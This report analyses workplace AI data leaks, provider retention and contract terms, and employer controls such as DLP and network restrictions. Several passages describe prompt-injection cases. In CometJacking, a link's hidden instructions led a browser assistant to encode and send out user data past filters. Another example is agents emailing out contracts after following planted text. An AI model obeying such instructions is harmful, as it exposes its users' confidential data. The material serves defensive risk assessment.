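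The conclusion doesn't follow from the 2025 shares, because IBM did not publish how many organisations used each type. If 400 of that year's 600 organisations bought an online service and 100 trained a model, the 29% would be about 23 incidents among 400 buyers, a rate of 6%. The 26% would be about 20 incidents among the 100 that trained a model, a rate of 20%. Training a model would then look more than three times as risky as buying. If the usage numbers were reversed, buying would look riskier.

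The causes IBM reported in 2026 better support its conclusion. The most common were compromised APIs, applications or plug-ins (27%) and cloud misconfigurations (27%). Both can happen whether a company builds or buys, though a buyer may depend on its supplier to find the fault.

### Do heavy users carry most of the risk?

A small group of employees accounts for much of the use of AI assistants. In the LayerX data that Akamai published, half of users had 12 or fewer AI conversations, the average was 36, and the heaviest 5% of users each had at least 144. Akamai concludes that this group creates ["disproportionate security exposure"] and advises companies to focus their security efforts on it.

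The published numbers show only roughly how much these people use assistants. The top 5% account for at least 20% of conversations, since 5% of users with 144 conversations each would contribute 7.2 to the average of 36. Their share could be as high as 84% if the other users had as few conversations as the figures allow. Akamai writes that heavy users generate the majority of interactions, which may be true, but these figures don't establish it.

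Neither Akamai nor LayerX's *State of AI Usage Report 2026* (2026) reports how often heavy users' conversations contain sensitive data. LayerX found sensitive data in 6.48% of all conversations. If that rate applied to everyone, a user with 12 conversations would have about a 55% chance of sharing something sensitive at least once, and a user with 144 would do so about nine times. Heavy users would then pose more risk only because they have more conversations. But they may be more careful than occasional users, or more likely to have a company licence, and either would lower their share of the risk.

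The worst uploads on record did not require heavy use; the New South Wales spreadsheet, for example, was a single file. An HR officer who opens an assistant twice a year to sort the payroll would be far below the top 5% of users, yet either conversation could expose every employee's salary. It is reasonable to train heavy users first, but a company that monitored only them could miss up to 80% of its conversations.

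LayerX's figures for individual products come closer to comparing deployment patterns.

| Product | Conversations under personal identities | Conversations with sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 99.83% | 12.63% |
| Copilot, consumer version | 63.92% | 8.31% |
| ChatGPT | 61.86% | 8.38% |
| Claude | 61.09% | 6.43% |
| Gemini, consumer version | 37.85% | 4.50% |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | 9.45% | 3.65% |
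| Gemini Enterprise | 1.85% | 6.14% |

Sensitive data is generally more common in products with more personal use, and LayerX takes this as a sign that company products operate in more controlled conditions. Gemini Enterprise is an exception because it has almost no personal use but a higher rate of sensitive data than consumer Gemini. It accounts for only about 2% of the conversations, so a few customers could have shifted its rate.

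Microsoft 365 Copilot's low rate may also reflect how LayerX measures leaks. The analyst can ask Copilot about the Fabrikam valuation without pasting anything. If LayerX's software mainly records what employees enter, it will show a lower rate for an assistant connected to company data than for a chatbot without that access, even if the assistant is no safer.

LayerX doesn't compare the two kinds of account within one product, which would be a fairer test. Most of what it counts as sensitive is personal data such as names and email addresses, and an employee might use ChatGPT for customer letters and Claude for code regardless of which account is open. Comparing figures from different security vendors is even less reliable, because Cyberhaven's rate for interactions is six times LayerX's rate for conversations.

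### How good is the evidence for each pattern?

Without leak rates, the best available way to rank deployment patterns is by the type of evidence linking them to leaks. Recorded incidents at real companies count most, then associations in surveys, then attacks that only researchers have carried out.

| Pattern | Strongest evidence | Did the data reach a stranger? |
|---|---|---|
| Personal accounts and unapproved tools | Recorded incidents at several employers, plus IBM's 43% | Journalists read shared chats; no known case from the uploads |
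| Many connected suppliers | Recorded incidents, plus IBM's 27% for APIs, applications and plug-ins | Yes, thieves used secrets from prompts |
| Exposed in-house platforms | Recorded exposures, plus IBM's 27% for cloud misconfigurations | Researchers only, as far as anyone knows |
| Broad permissions | A few press reports, plus laboratory tests | Colleagues, according to those reports |
| Outside content with an outbound channel | Laboratory demonstrations, plus a few survey answers | Researchers only, as far as anyone knows |
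| No auditing | No published comparison | Does not apply |

Personal accounts come first because several employers have confirmed uploads and the survey figure is large. However, a huge number of people use these accounts, and only a handful of incidents are on the public record. Most uploads probably never reach anyone who would misuse them. Employers reliably lose control over data uploaded to a personal account, but a leak is much less certain.

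The evidence on suppliers is better in one respect, because Dragos planted canary tokens that caught thieves using what they had stolen. IBM also found that supply chain breaches were associated with costs $227,250 above average, the largest increase among the 30 factors it examined. That figure measures cost after a breach, so it doesn't show that companies with more suppliers have more breaches.

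IBM's figures on access controls are weak evidence about broad permissions because they concern controls on AI models and data. A company could have excellent controls of this kind and still leave its payroll spreadsheet open to every employee.

Assistants that read outside content and can also send data out rank low because nobody has publicly identified a victim, but there may be some. In IBM's 2025 survey, 17% of the organisations with an AI incident, or about 13, reported prompt injection. Those incidents may have been as minor as someone tricking a customer chatbot into being rude, and IBM did not publish what, if anything, the organisations lost. The weakness also exists outside Microsoft's and OpenAI's products. Akamai describes CometJacking, LayerX's demonstration against the assistant built into Comet, a browser from the AI company Perplexity. A link carried hidden instructions,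 and the assistant encoded the user's data before sending it out, so checks for sensitive text did not recognise it.

This pattern could quickly become more common. LayerX found that only 0.16% of users, or about six people in a company of 4,000, used connectors to link an assistant to other applications, but those users linked 4.5 applications on average. The count seems to cover mainly links that users add to ChatGPT, and it probably leaves out Microsoft 365 Copilot, which searches company mail by design. So few people use connectors that we would expect few victims even if connectors were risky, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that connecting more applications is safe.

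These patterns can also occur together, but the available figures treat them separately. An employee who links a work mailbox to a personal assistant combines a personal account with outside content and possibly an outbound channel. IBM measured each of its 30 cost factors in isolation, so its results can't show whether two weaknesses together are worse than the sum of their separate effects.

A lack of auditing comes last because it can't cause a leak by itself. It affects whether and how soon a company finds out about one, which distorts surveys. Suppose 100 companies audit their employees' AI use, 100 don't, and 40 in each group have an incident. If the auditing companies notice 80% of their incidents and the others notice 30%, the first group will report 32 and the second 12, and auditing will appear to nearly triple the risk. A company that starts auditing should therefore expect its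 incident count to rise even if its employees become more careful. The same distortion affects every deployment pattern that security teams can see more easily than others.

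## What do buyers now demand from assistant providers?

Buyers have no leak rates to compare, so they have to compare what providers promise. In 2026 the main dispute was over zero data retention. Anthropic stopped offering it for its strongest models in June. Many customers in regulated industries said they couldn't work without it, and by late November Anthropic was testing a system that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud storage.

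### What the standard terms promise

Personal and company accounts come with very different terms, even when the product looks the same on the screen.

| Account | Does the provider train on the content? | How long does the provider normally keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal | Yes, unless the user opts out | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Enterprise | Not by default | Until someone deletes it, or for a period the employer sets |
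| OpenAI API | Not by default | Up to 30 days in monitoring logs |
| Claude, personal | If the user allows it | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days; up to five years, de-identified, if used for training |
| Claude Enterprise | Not without permission | Until someone deletes it, or for a period the employer sets |
| Anthropic API | Not without permission | Up to 30 days |
| Gemini, personal | Yes, unless the user turns it off | 18 months, or up to three years if a person has reviewed it |
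| Microsoft 365 Copilot | No | For as long as the employer's own policy requires |

A company account doesn't necessarily store less data. According to OpenAI's *Data governance and compliance* (2025), ChatGPT Enterprise saves chats indefinitely by default, and the shortest period an employer can set is 90 days. Anthropic also keeps Claude Enterprise data indefinitely unless the employer sets a period. Setting one doesn't remove artifacts (documents or small programs made with Claude) published with a public link. If the analyst had published a summary of the Fabrikam contract that way, it would stay online after the chat was deleted.

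Suspected misuse can greatly extend the retention period. Anthropic may keep a business customer's flagged chats for two years and the safety scores for seven, the same as for personal accounts, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* It keeps data submitted with feedback for five years, so an employee who rates an answer could override the employer's retention policy for that conversation. On Azure OpenAI, which lets companies build on OpenAI's models in Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft kept prompts for up to 30 days to detect abuse unless it had approved the customer for reduced monitoring, according to a Microsoft employee's answer in *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025* (Singh, 2025). Terms.Law, which assesses privacy terms automatically, found in June 2026 that Google kept chats from personal Gemini accounts for 72 hours even when the user had switched off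 activity history.

The type of company account also affects who may read a prompt. OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* names 19 outside companies that may handle customers' data. Two of them, TaskUs and Accenture, help moderate content that OpenAI's models have flagged in the API and ChatGPT Business, partly from the Philippines. For ChatGPT Enterprise, they moderate only GPTs, the customised versions of ChatGPT that users build. OpenAI shares only samples of flagged content, so most customers' prompts will never reach a moderator. But an insurer's fraud investigators would probably trigger more flags than most users because they routinely write about crimes.

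Buyers often ask where the provider stores their data, but the provider may process it elsewhere. OpenAI offers eligible API customers ten storage regions, but it runs the model inside the chosen region in only three of them: the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates. A British company can therefore have its content stored in the UK but processed abroad. Account and billing data may be stored anywhere, and for models released since March 2026, choosing a region costs 10% extra. Location affects which country's courts and authorities can most easily demand the data, but it does very little to prevent theft.

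### What the contract leaves with the customer

A company that sends personal data to a provider usually signs a data processing agreement, which European law requires. OpenAI's *Data Processing Addendum*, in force since January 2026, defines "customer data" as personal data, and OpenAI promises to report a breach of that data "without undue delay". Like the EU's breach rules, this promise is limited to personal data, so it would not cover the Fabrikam valuation. A buyer mainly worried about prices, contracts or designs has to find an equivalent promise in the main services agreement or negotiate one.

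OpenAI also agrees to tell the customer, where the law allows, if a law enforcement authority demands the customer's data. That clause doesn't mention private litigants, such as the newspapers that obtained 20 million ChatGPT conversations. The customer may audit OpenAI once a year at its own expense, to the extent that data protection law requires, though OpenAI may sometimes offer a summary of its auditors' reports instead. If OpenAI adds a subcontractor, the customer has 30 days to object. If the two sides can't find a solution, either may end the affected service, and OpenAI refunds prepaid fees. The customer can't veto the subcontractor, and the right to leave is of little use to a company that has already built its claims system around the product.

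OpenAI's *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, take precedence over the customer's main agreement if the two conflict. They matter most for connected assistants. OpenAI does not accept responsibility for data once ChatGPT has passed it to an outside company's app, and it does not warrant that content in beta features will be secure. Customers are responsible for what ChatGPT's agent features do and share on their behalf. If an agent followed planted instructions and emailed out a contract, OpenAI could cite that clause, and a customer who blamed the product would be arguing against the written terms.

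### The dispute over zero data retention

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, it began keeping prompts and answers for 30 days, even for customers who had zero data retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that checking each request and then deleting it would miss attacks that are visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt in the hope that one will work.

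By default, no Anthropic employee can read retained conversations. If automated systems flag one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* slightly overstated the retention rule by describing it as overriding earlier zero-retention agreements, because customers could keep zero retention with older models and switch on storage only in the workspaces that used the new ones. But a bank that had promised its own clients zero retention had to choose between keeping that promise and using the new models.

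On 19 August OpenAI announced a different approach, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) proposes leaving the content in storage that the customer controls and having automated software look for patterns there, so that OpenAI would learn only the type and severity of a problem. Anthropic announced a similar system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, 13 days later. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes work with more than 100 customers, including a group that represents the security chiefs of the largest American banks. That work must have started before OpenAI's announcement, though competition may have sped it up.

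The customers wanted the logs in cloud accounts they already used, since giving a new supplier access to sensitive data would mean notifying clients and changing contracts. They wanted their own encryption keys and access rules. They also wanted their own staff to review any alert, because strict rules govern who may see privileged legal papers or unpublished financial information. Anthropic's account is a product announcement full of customer praise, but it is still the best evidence of what large buyers want, because Anthropic changed its product to meet these demands. However, these buyers are unusually powerful, including every American bank that regulators class as important to the global financial system, and a smaller company could not have obtained the change alone.

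Anthropic opened the monitoring system to public testing in November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Claude's inputs and outputs go to the customer's own cloud storage. Software examines them across requests and, if it finds a worrying pattern, opens a "safety case" containing no prompts or answers. The customer's security team then looks up the conversations itself. Amazon and Google run the monitoring on their own clouds. Microsoft's Foundry service did not yet support the system.

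This arrangement moves the archive to the customer, which now holds a searchable store of everything its employees asked. The customer could leave that store open to the internet, as 302.ai did with its own, and an opponent in a lawsuit can demand it from the customer directly. The arrangement also wouldn't stop the live copying of prompts that Dragos suspected.

Until the new system is widely available, buyers can get zero retention only with limits. Anthropic's *Covered Models* keeps 30-day retention as the default for Fable 5.2, the newest generally available model. It offers eligible customers temporary zero retention for internal business uses, which Anthropic may withdraw. OpenAI still grants zero retention to API customers it approves, but it may exclude particular models for particular customers after written notice. In some of those cases, it may keep flagged content and have people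 review it.

Zero retention doesn't cover every feature of OpenAI's API either. OpenAI keeps files, batch jobs, fine-tuning data and the document indexes called vector stores until the customer deletes them. An insurer that built a search tool on a vector store would have its claims documents on OpenAI's servers even with zero retention switched on. Prompt caching, which speeds up repeated requests, can leave an encrypted, processed form of the prompt on a machine for up to 24 hours. OpenAI also keeps images that its software flags as possible child abuse material. Data sent to a connected outside service is subject to that service's rules.

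### What certificates and tests cover

Providers usually answer security questions with a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm assesses the provider's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls were suitably designed on a given date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often six or twelve months. The auditor might take 25 employees who left the provider and check that each one lost access on time. The criteria fall into five categories, and only security is compulsory. Confidentiality, privacy, availability and processing integrity are optional, so two companies with "SOC 2" on their websites may have had different audits. OpenAI states that its audit covered security and confidentiality.

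The full audit report, which providers usually share under a confidentiality agreement, is more useful than the logo because it lists the tests that failed and the controls that the auditor assumed the customer would operate. Those controls normally include setting correct file permissions, so a provider can pass every test while a connected assistant shows the payroll spreadsheet to employees who shouldn't see it.

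ISO certificates mostly concern how a company manages a subject such as security or privacy. OpenAI lists ISO/IEC 27001, on information security, and three related standards on cloud services and privacy. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, covers the management of AI. An outside body checks that the organisation assigns responsibility for its AI systems, assesses their risks and reviews its own work. That may well improve how a provider handles a newly reported flaw. But the certificate isn't a test of the product, and a company could hold it while its assistant still followed instructions hidden in an email.

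A penetration test comes closer, because hired specialists try to break in. Its value depends on what they test and how long they have. McKinsey's testers missed the flaw in Lilli, and a test of a provider's website and login pages would not show whether planted text can make the assistant load a picture from an attacker's server. A buyer should ask whether the testers attacked the assistant while its access to email, files and the web was switched on.

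### Which clause helps against which failure

| Clause | What it can prevent or limit | What it does not affect |
|---|---|---|
| No training | A future model reproducing the text for someone else | Oversharing, prompt injection, theft of stored chats |
| Short retention | Theft of old chats, and later legal demands for them | Theft before the period ends |
| Zero data retention | The same, for content the provider would have stored | Excluded features, the customer's own logs, live copying of prompts |
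| Limits on human review | Reading by staff or contractors | Software flaws |
| Fixed storage region | Some demands from foreign authorities | Theft, prompt injection |
| Subcontractor notice | Copies at companies the buyer has not checked | Failures at companies it has accepted |
| Prompt incident notice | Delay in warning the people affected | The leak itself |

Buyers ask most often about the no-training clause, but it would have made little difference in the documented cases. None of the public cases described so far involved a model repeating a company's document to a stranger because it had been trained on that document. The clause is still worth having, but it is standard in business accounts, so it shouldn't use up a buyer's bargaining power.

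Retention limits deserve more of the effort because they affect both theft and lawsuits. A 90-day limit would have removed about nine-tenths of Lilli's archive, though an outside provider can take up to 30 more days to delete chats. The company would lose older chats, which employees may find useful.

None of these clauses corrects file permissions or prevents an employee from using a personal account, where the employee has accepted different terms. To guard against prompt injection, a buyer would need promises about the product itself, for example that the assistant won't load external images, that administrators can turn off web requests, and that the provider will report any flaw that could have leaked the customer's data, even one it has already fixed.

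### What supervisors and clients require

Financial companies have less freedom to accept a provider's standard terms. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to banks and most insurers since January 2025, requires contracts with technology suppliers to state where the supplier will process and store data. Suppliers must also help when an incident occurs, either free or at a price agreed beforehand. If the service supports a critical or important function, the company and its supervisor need unrestricted rights to inspect the supplier, and the company needs a workable plan for leaving. Standard terms that allow one audit a year, at the customer's expense and replaceable by a summary, fall well short of that. An insurer that used ChatGPT to help decide claims would therefore need additional terms.

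The act also puts suppliers that European supervisors consider critical under direct oversight. The first group, named in November 2025, included Microsoft and Google Cloud but not OpenAI or Anthropic. Insurers that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic therefore have to do more of the checking themselves.

American bank regulators took a looser approach in joint guidance issued in June 2023. They advised banks to investigate a supplier before signing, negotiate suitable terms, keep monitoring it and plan for the end of the relationship, with more effort where the activity is critical. The guidance isn't legally binding, and the regulators recognised that some banks have little bargaining power. They said those banks should work out which risks remain and decide whether they can accept them. Banks remain responsible for customers' data even when they hire a supplier.

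European data protection authorities have taken the same view of Microsoft 365. In March 2024 the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, found that the European Commission had broken data protection rules through its use of the software, partly because the Commission's contract didn't specify clearly enough which personal data Microsoft could collect and for which purposes. The supervisor closed the case in July 2025, after the Commission and Microsoft changed the contract and the arrangements for transferring data abroad. The case concerned the office software in general, not Copilot, but it shows that a customer can be at fault for accepting vague terms and that even Microsoft will change them for a large enough customer.

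Law firms get their requirements from clients. Many large companies send their lawyers written instructions, called outside counsel guidelines, and some now forbid generative AI on their matters without consent. A firm with 200 clients might have several incompatible sets of instructions, with one client banning AI, another allowing only tools that store nothing, and a third expecting lower bills because the firm uses AI. The simplest solution is to apply the strictest rule to everyone, but then the third client doesn't get the lower bills it expects. To follow each client's rules separately, the assistant has to keep track of which client each document belongs to.

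### Ten questions for an insurer to ask

Suppose a Dutch insurer with 900 employees wants an assistant to summarise claims files. The files contain medical reports, bank details and letters from claimants and their lawyers. The letters matter because their authors are outsiders with money at stake, and any of them could plant text for the assistant to read. The insurer could ask a provider:

1. Which accounts and features does your no-training promise cover, and does rating an answer change it?
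2. For each feature and model we will use, what do you store, for how long, and what can extend that period?
3. Which of your staff and contractors can read our content, and will we see a record of each access?
4. In which countries will you store our data, and in which will you process it?
5. Which subcontractors will receive it, and what happens if we object to a new one?
6. How soon will you tell us about an incident, and does that include confidential business data?
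7. Does your latest SOC 2 Type 2 report cover this product, and which tests failed?
8. Who has tested this product for prompt injection with files and email connected, and what did they get out?
9. Does the assistant check our file permissions at every request, and which outbound channels can we switch off?
10. Can our supervisor inspect you, and how will you show that you have deleted our data when we leave?

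The answers below are invented, but the evasive ones resemble what providers publish.

| Question | Adequate answer | Evasive answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Storage | "We keep chats for the 90 days you set, then delete them within 30. Your document index stays until you delete it. We may keep flagged chats for two years." | "We offer zero data retention and never train on your data." |
| 6. Incidents | "Within 24 hours of confirming it, for all your content, with the affected users and dates." | "We will notify you without undue delay, as the law requires." |
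| 8. Prompt injection | "An outside firm tested it in September. It got data out through one route, which we closed. Here is its summary, and this setting blocks outside links." | "We are SOC 2 certified and undergo regular penetration tests." |

The evasive answers may all be true. Zero retention might cover the insurer's chats but not its document index, where the medical reports would be. The adequate answer is less flattering because the provider discloses that it sometimes stores data for two years, but it lets the insurer give its policyholders accurate information.

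A fixed deadline in the second answer matters more to policyholders than to the insurer's legal position. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives the insurer 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the authority, and European regulators generally start counting when the provider informs the insurer. If the provider took three weeks to do so, the insurer would not be late, but policyholders would spend those weeks not knowing that strangers might have their medical reports.

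Providers will probably give their weakest answers to the question about prompt injection, because describing a successful attack would help other attackers and give competitors a selling point. During a trial, the insurer could run its own test by putting a harmless instruction in a letter from a made-up claimant, such as one telling the assistant to add a link to a test page on the insurer's website, and then asking for a summary of the file. If the link appears in the summary, the assistant has followed instructions in a claimant's letter. If it doesn't, that is only mild reassurance, because a real attacker would try more than one wording.

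## What have companies changed inside, and does it work?

No contract with a provider covers personal accounts or careless file permissions, so employers have to deal with both themselves. In 2023 several well-known companies tried banning chat assistants, and some have since given their staff an approved one with added controls.

### From bans to approved assistants

*Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) reported that Samsung Electronics sent its staff a memo on 1 May 2023 banning programs like ChatGPT at work. Employees who broke its security rules could lose their jobs. Besides the source code, an employee had reportedly given ChatGPT a whole meeting to turn into minutes. Samsung later described the ban as temporary and promised to build its own tools for translating and summarising documents.

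In June 2026 Samsung's Device eXperience division, which makes its phones and appliances, approved ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude after a pilot with about 2,500 employees, according to Inven Global's *Samsung Electronics Officially Approves Use of External Generative AI Tools*. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI announced in *Samsung Electronics brings ChatGPT and Codex to employees* (2026) that all Samsung Electronics employees in Korea and all of the division's staff worldwide would get ChatGPT Enterprise. Neither announcement mentioned the 2023 uploads.

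The American bank JPMorgan Chase restricted ChatGPT in 2023. Teresa Heitsenrether, its chief data and analytics officer, explained the restriction in NBC DFW's *JPMorgan Chase is giving its employees an AI assistant*, calling the bank's data a "key differentiator" and saying "we don't want it being used to train the model". In summer 2024 the bank released LLM Suite, its own portal to outside companies' models, starting with OpenAI's. LLM Suite went from no users to 200,000 in eight months, partly because employees asked for it, according to JPMorganChase's *LLM Suite named 2025 “Innovation of the Year” by American Banker* (2025). *JPMorganChase Leadership in the Age of GenAI* (2025) reports that half of the users opened it several times a day.

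Both companies eventually resumed sending data to outside providers, under business terms instead of consumer ones. The bank's numbers show that staff wanted an assistant, but neither company has published anything on whether its staff stopped using personal accounts.

Some employers are still adding restrictions. On 16 February 2026 the European Parliament told its members that it had disabled built-in AI features on their work tablets. Its IT department could not guarantee the security of data uploaded to AI companies' servers and was still working out how much the features shared, according to Cyber Daily's *EU Parliament prohibits AI features on lawmaker devices to mitigate cyber risk* (2026). The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) reported that the features included writing assistants. A rule against chatbots would not have covered these, but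 a member who tapped a button to improve the wording of a confidential letter could have sent the letter to a cloud service.

### How many companies have rules and controls

IBM's annual study covers only organisations that had a breach. In the 2026 edition, 32% of them had a finished policy for managing AI or detecting its unapproved use, down from 37% a year earlier. The share still writing one rose from 22% to 33%, and the share with no policy under way fell from 41% to 35%, according to ComplexDiscovery.

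| Control | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict approval before deploying AI | 45% | 38% |
| Software for governing AI | 39% | 33% |
| A governance framework | 39% | 33% |
| Staff training on AI risks | 36% | 30% |
| Regular audits for unapproved AI | 34% | 29% |
| Adversarial testing | 22% | 25% |
| Governance and security teams working together | not asked | 19% |

Five of the six comparable controls became less common, each falling by five to seven percentage points. Companies are unlikely to have given up five different practices at nearly the same rate. IBM draws a new sample each year and changed the list of answers in 2026, so the new sample or the new list may explain most of the drop. Or perhaps more of the 2026 companies were new to AI and hadn't set up any controls yet, which would be a real problem, but a different one from companies abandoning controls they already had.

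The 19% comes from a question that IBM asked for the first time. Respondents could choose several answers, so the other 81% did not necessarily keep their governance and security teams apart. According to Security Management, IBM warned of blind spots and conflicting policies where the two teams don't cooperate. For example, a governance team might approve an assistant for the marketing department without telling the security team, which would keep blocking it. Marketing staff would then have a good reason to use the assistant on their phones.

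Coker reported that 98% of respondents to BlackFog's survey of security leaders had a policy on AI use, far above IBM's figure. A single page of rules would count in BlackFog's survey, while IBM asked about policies that manage AI or detect shadow AI. Only 56% of BlackFog's respondents backed their policies with comprehensive technical controls, and 35% had a written list of what staff must not enter into prompts but no software to enforce it. Half of Netskope's customers also lack enforceable data protection rules for AI apps.

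### Company logins and blocks on personal accounts

A company login lets employees open the assistant with the same account they use for work email. The provider can also synchronise its user list with the company's staff directory, so that someone who resigns loses access when the personnel department closes their record. OpenAI added this feature to ChatGPT Enterprise. The login does not stop employees from signing in to a personal account in the same browser.

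Companies can block that second login on their own networks. OpenAI's *Corporate Network Controls in ChatGPT Enterprise* and Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describe almost the same method. The company's network equipment intercepts each request to the assistant and adds a line identifying the approved workspace. The provider then refuses any account outside that workspace. This is better than blocking the whole site because employees can still open the approved assistant.

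The method has several gaps. People can use ChatGPT without logging in, which the company has to block separately. The phone and desktop apps reject intercepted connections unless the company has installed its own certificate on each device, and blocking the apps outright would also lock out employees with enterprise accounts. Most importantly, Anthropic does not restrict a request that arrives without the added line, so an employee on a home network or a personal phone can log in to any account.

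Anthropic offers two further controls for accounts tied to a company's email domain. The company can claim the domain, which closes personal Claude accounts opened with work addresses. That would deal with some of the personal subscriptions that Akamai found under corporate logins. The company can also stop outside accounts from connecting to its mail and files, as Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your Enterprise* explains. An employee could then no longer link a work mailbox to a personal Claude account, the combination that made attacks like CoSnitch dangerous to companies. But the setting leaves existing connections in place and doesn't alert administrators to blocked attempts. It also lets a connection through if the outside service doesn't share the account's identity.

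Blocking whole products is simpler. Netskope found that 90% of its customers do so and that the average customer actively blocks ten AI apps. The most commonly blocked are ZeroGPT, which needs the full text of a document to check whether a machine wrote it, and DeepSeek. Netskope considers these blocks very effective because the average customer used only eight AI apps, up from six, in a year when the number Netskope tracked rose from 317 to more than 1,600. That is weak evidence, because few employees would have tried hundreds of new apps anyway and Netskope sells blocking tools.

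The UK's National Cyber Security Centre doubts that blocking is enough. It advises reducing shadow AI rather than trying to eliminate it, and talking openly with staff about the tools they want, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns Shadow AI Creates New Security Risks*.

### Checks on what people paste

Data loss prevention (DLP) software on an employee's computer can stop text before it leaves. Microsoft's Edge browser can inspect what people type or paste into the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and DeepSeek and block it from being sent. Other browsers and apps need a separate network product. The DLP policies on Copilot itself restrict what the approved assistant may process but have no effect on what employees paste into ChatGPT, so Microsoft's *Deploy Endpoint and Browser DLP Policies for AI Data Locations* recommends running both kinds of policy.

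The main difficulty is false alarms. Suppose a company's staff send 10,000 prompts a day and 260 of them are sensitive, which is the 2.6% rate implied by Harmonic Security's data. If the software catches 80% of those and wrongly stops 3% of the rest, it will raise 208 correct alerts and 292 false ones, so most warnings will be false. A company can allow for this by letting people override warnings, an option Microsoft offers, for instance, when someone pastes a credit card number into ChatGPT. But employees who have overridden many false warnings will probably start overriding them without reading them.

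Training should help people recognise sensitive material that software misses, such as the walk-away price in a negotiation, but it is less likely to change the behaviour of people who already know the rules. MSP Channel's *The rising risks of shadow AI in the workplace* reports a BlackFog survey in which 60% of respondents said they would accept security risks to work more efficiently or meet a deadline. Senior executives were more likely than junior staff to put speed first.

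Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells information services to hospitals, commissioned a survey of more than 500 American healthcare workers. Among care providers who had used unapproved tools, 45% did so mainly to work faster and 24% because the tools worked better than the approved ones. These percentages are rough, because only 17% of all respondents, fewer than 100 people, admitted using unapproved tools, and not all of them were providers. Still, the results suggest that workers will leave a slow or limited approved assistant for a better one, however good their training is.

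The law firm CMS advises that a policy alone is unlikely to change the amount of shadow AI in a workplace, and that an unexplained ban risks making employees hide it more.

### Tidying permissions and applying labels

Before connecting an assistant to its files, a company can list the sites and folders that are open to everyone, ask each owner whether that is intended, and restrict access where it isn't. The payroll spreadsheet that leaked salaries through a connected assistant would be on that list, and its owner could correct the permissions in a minute.

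A company with 4,000 employees may have thousands of such sites, and some of their owners will have left. Software can find the open ones, but it can't always identify which ones should be open. A scanner that reads only permissions might not distinguish the holiday rules from the salary list. Staff also keep creating links that are open to everyone after the clean-up ends. A cautious company would first hide its personnel, legal and finance sites from the assistant, then restore its access to each one when the owner has confirmed the permissions.

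Even when staff remember to apply a label, it can work in one Microsoft program and not in another. *Microsoft Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails, Risking CX Data Security* (Willing, 2026) quotes Microsoft's documentation on a setting that keeps labelled content away from Copilot in specific Office apps. The content "remains available to Microsoft 365 Copilot for other scenarios", including Teams and Copilot Chat. An administrator who tested the label on the Fabrikam valuation in one of those Office apps could therefore believe it was protected while the chat window still used it, so the test has to cover every place where staff can ask a question.

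### Audits, logs and the employee's privacy

An audit looks for tools the company doesn't know about. ComplexDiscovery suggests checking network traffic, browser data, login records and expense claims for AI subscriptions. Expense claims are easy to overlook, but they would reveal an employee who pays for a personal account and seeks reimbursement.

Asking people directly works less well. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a global study of 48,000 people in which 44% admitted using AI against their employer's policies and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. They were answering researchers, and would probably admit much less in a company questionnaire that recorded their names.

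An enterprise account for the approved assistant lets the employer search logged prompts, preserve them for a lawsuit, and find and delete sensitive data. The logs are useful after an incident, but they don't include anything from personal accounts, and they are another store of confidential conversations to protect.

This monitoring can also reduce employees' privacy. People ask assistants about illnesses, debts and quarrels with their manager, sometimes on a work computer during lunch. To add the approved-workspace line, the company's equipment has to decrypt the traffic, so it could also read those questions. If an employee opened a personal Claude account with a work email address, Anthropic may link it to the employer's account, and the employer's administrators may then be able to monitor it and read its contents, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Claude · Claude.ai Terms of Service*.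 Anthropic promises to notify the user before linking the accounts, unless the employer is responsible for doing so or has already done so.

European law limits how far an employer may go in monitoring staff. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in *Bărbulescu v. Romania* that the Romanian courts had failed to protect an engineer whose employer read his private messages on a work account. They had not properly checked whether the employer had warned him beforehand about the nature and extent of the monitoring. A company that logs prompts in Europe should at least tell its staff what it records, who can read it and for how long.

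A company can also collect less data about how its employees use AI. Aona AI, which sells monitoring of AI use, checks prompts before employees submit them and does not keep the raw text. This is kinder to staff, but if a customer list leaks, the company won't have the text to work out whose details were in it. Closer monitoring may push employees to use chat assistants on their own phones, where the company can't see what they type.

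### Does an approved assistant reduce unapproved use?

The best published evidence comes from Netskope. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47%, and the share using accounts managed by their employer rose from 25% to 62%. TechCentral.ie's *Risky shadow AI use remains widespread* (2026) gives the dates. Employers want this shift, and it happened while companies were buying licences.

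But the number of AI users in the average organisation tripled in the same period. A company that started with 100 users, 78 of them on personal accounts, would have 300 users a year later, 141 of them on personal accounts. The number of people using personal accounts would have risen by about 80%, even though their share fell from 78% to 47%. The approved accounts may mostly have gone to people who had not used AI before.

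The share of users switching between personal and company accounts grew from 4% to 9%, which Netskope attributes to approved tools lacking features or convenience. In BlackFog's survey, 34% used free versions of tools their company had approved. An employee might do this because the company ran out of licences, or because their personal account can draw on earlier conversations.

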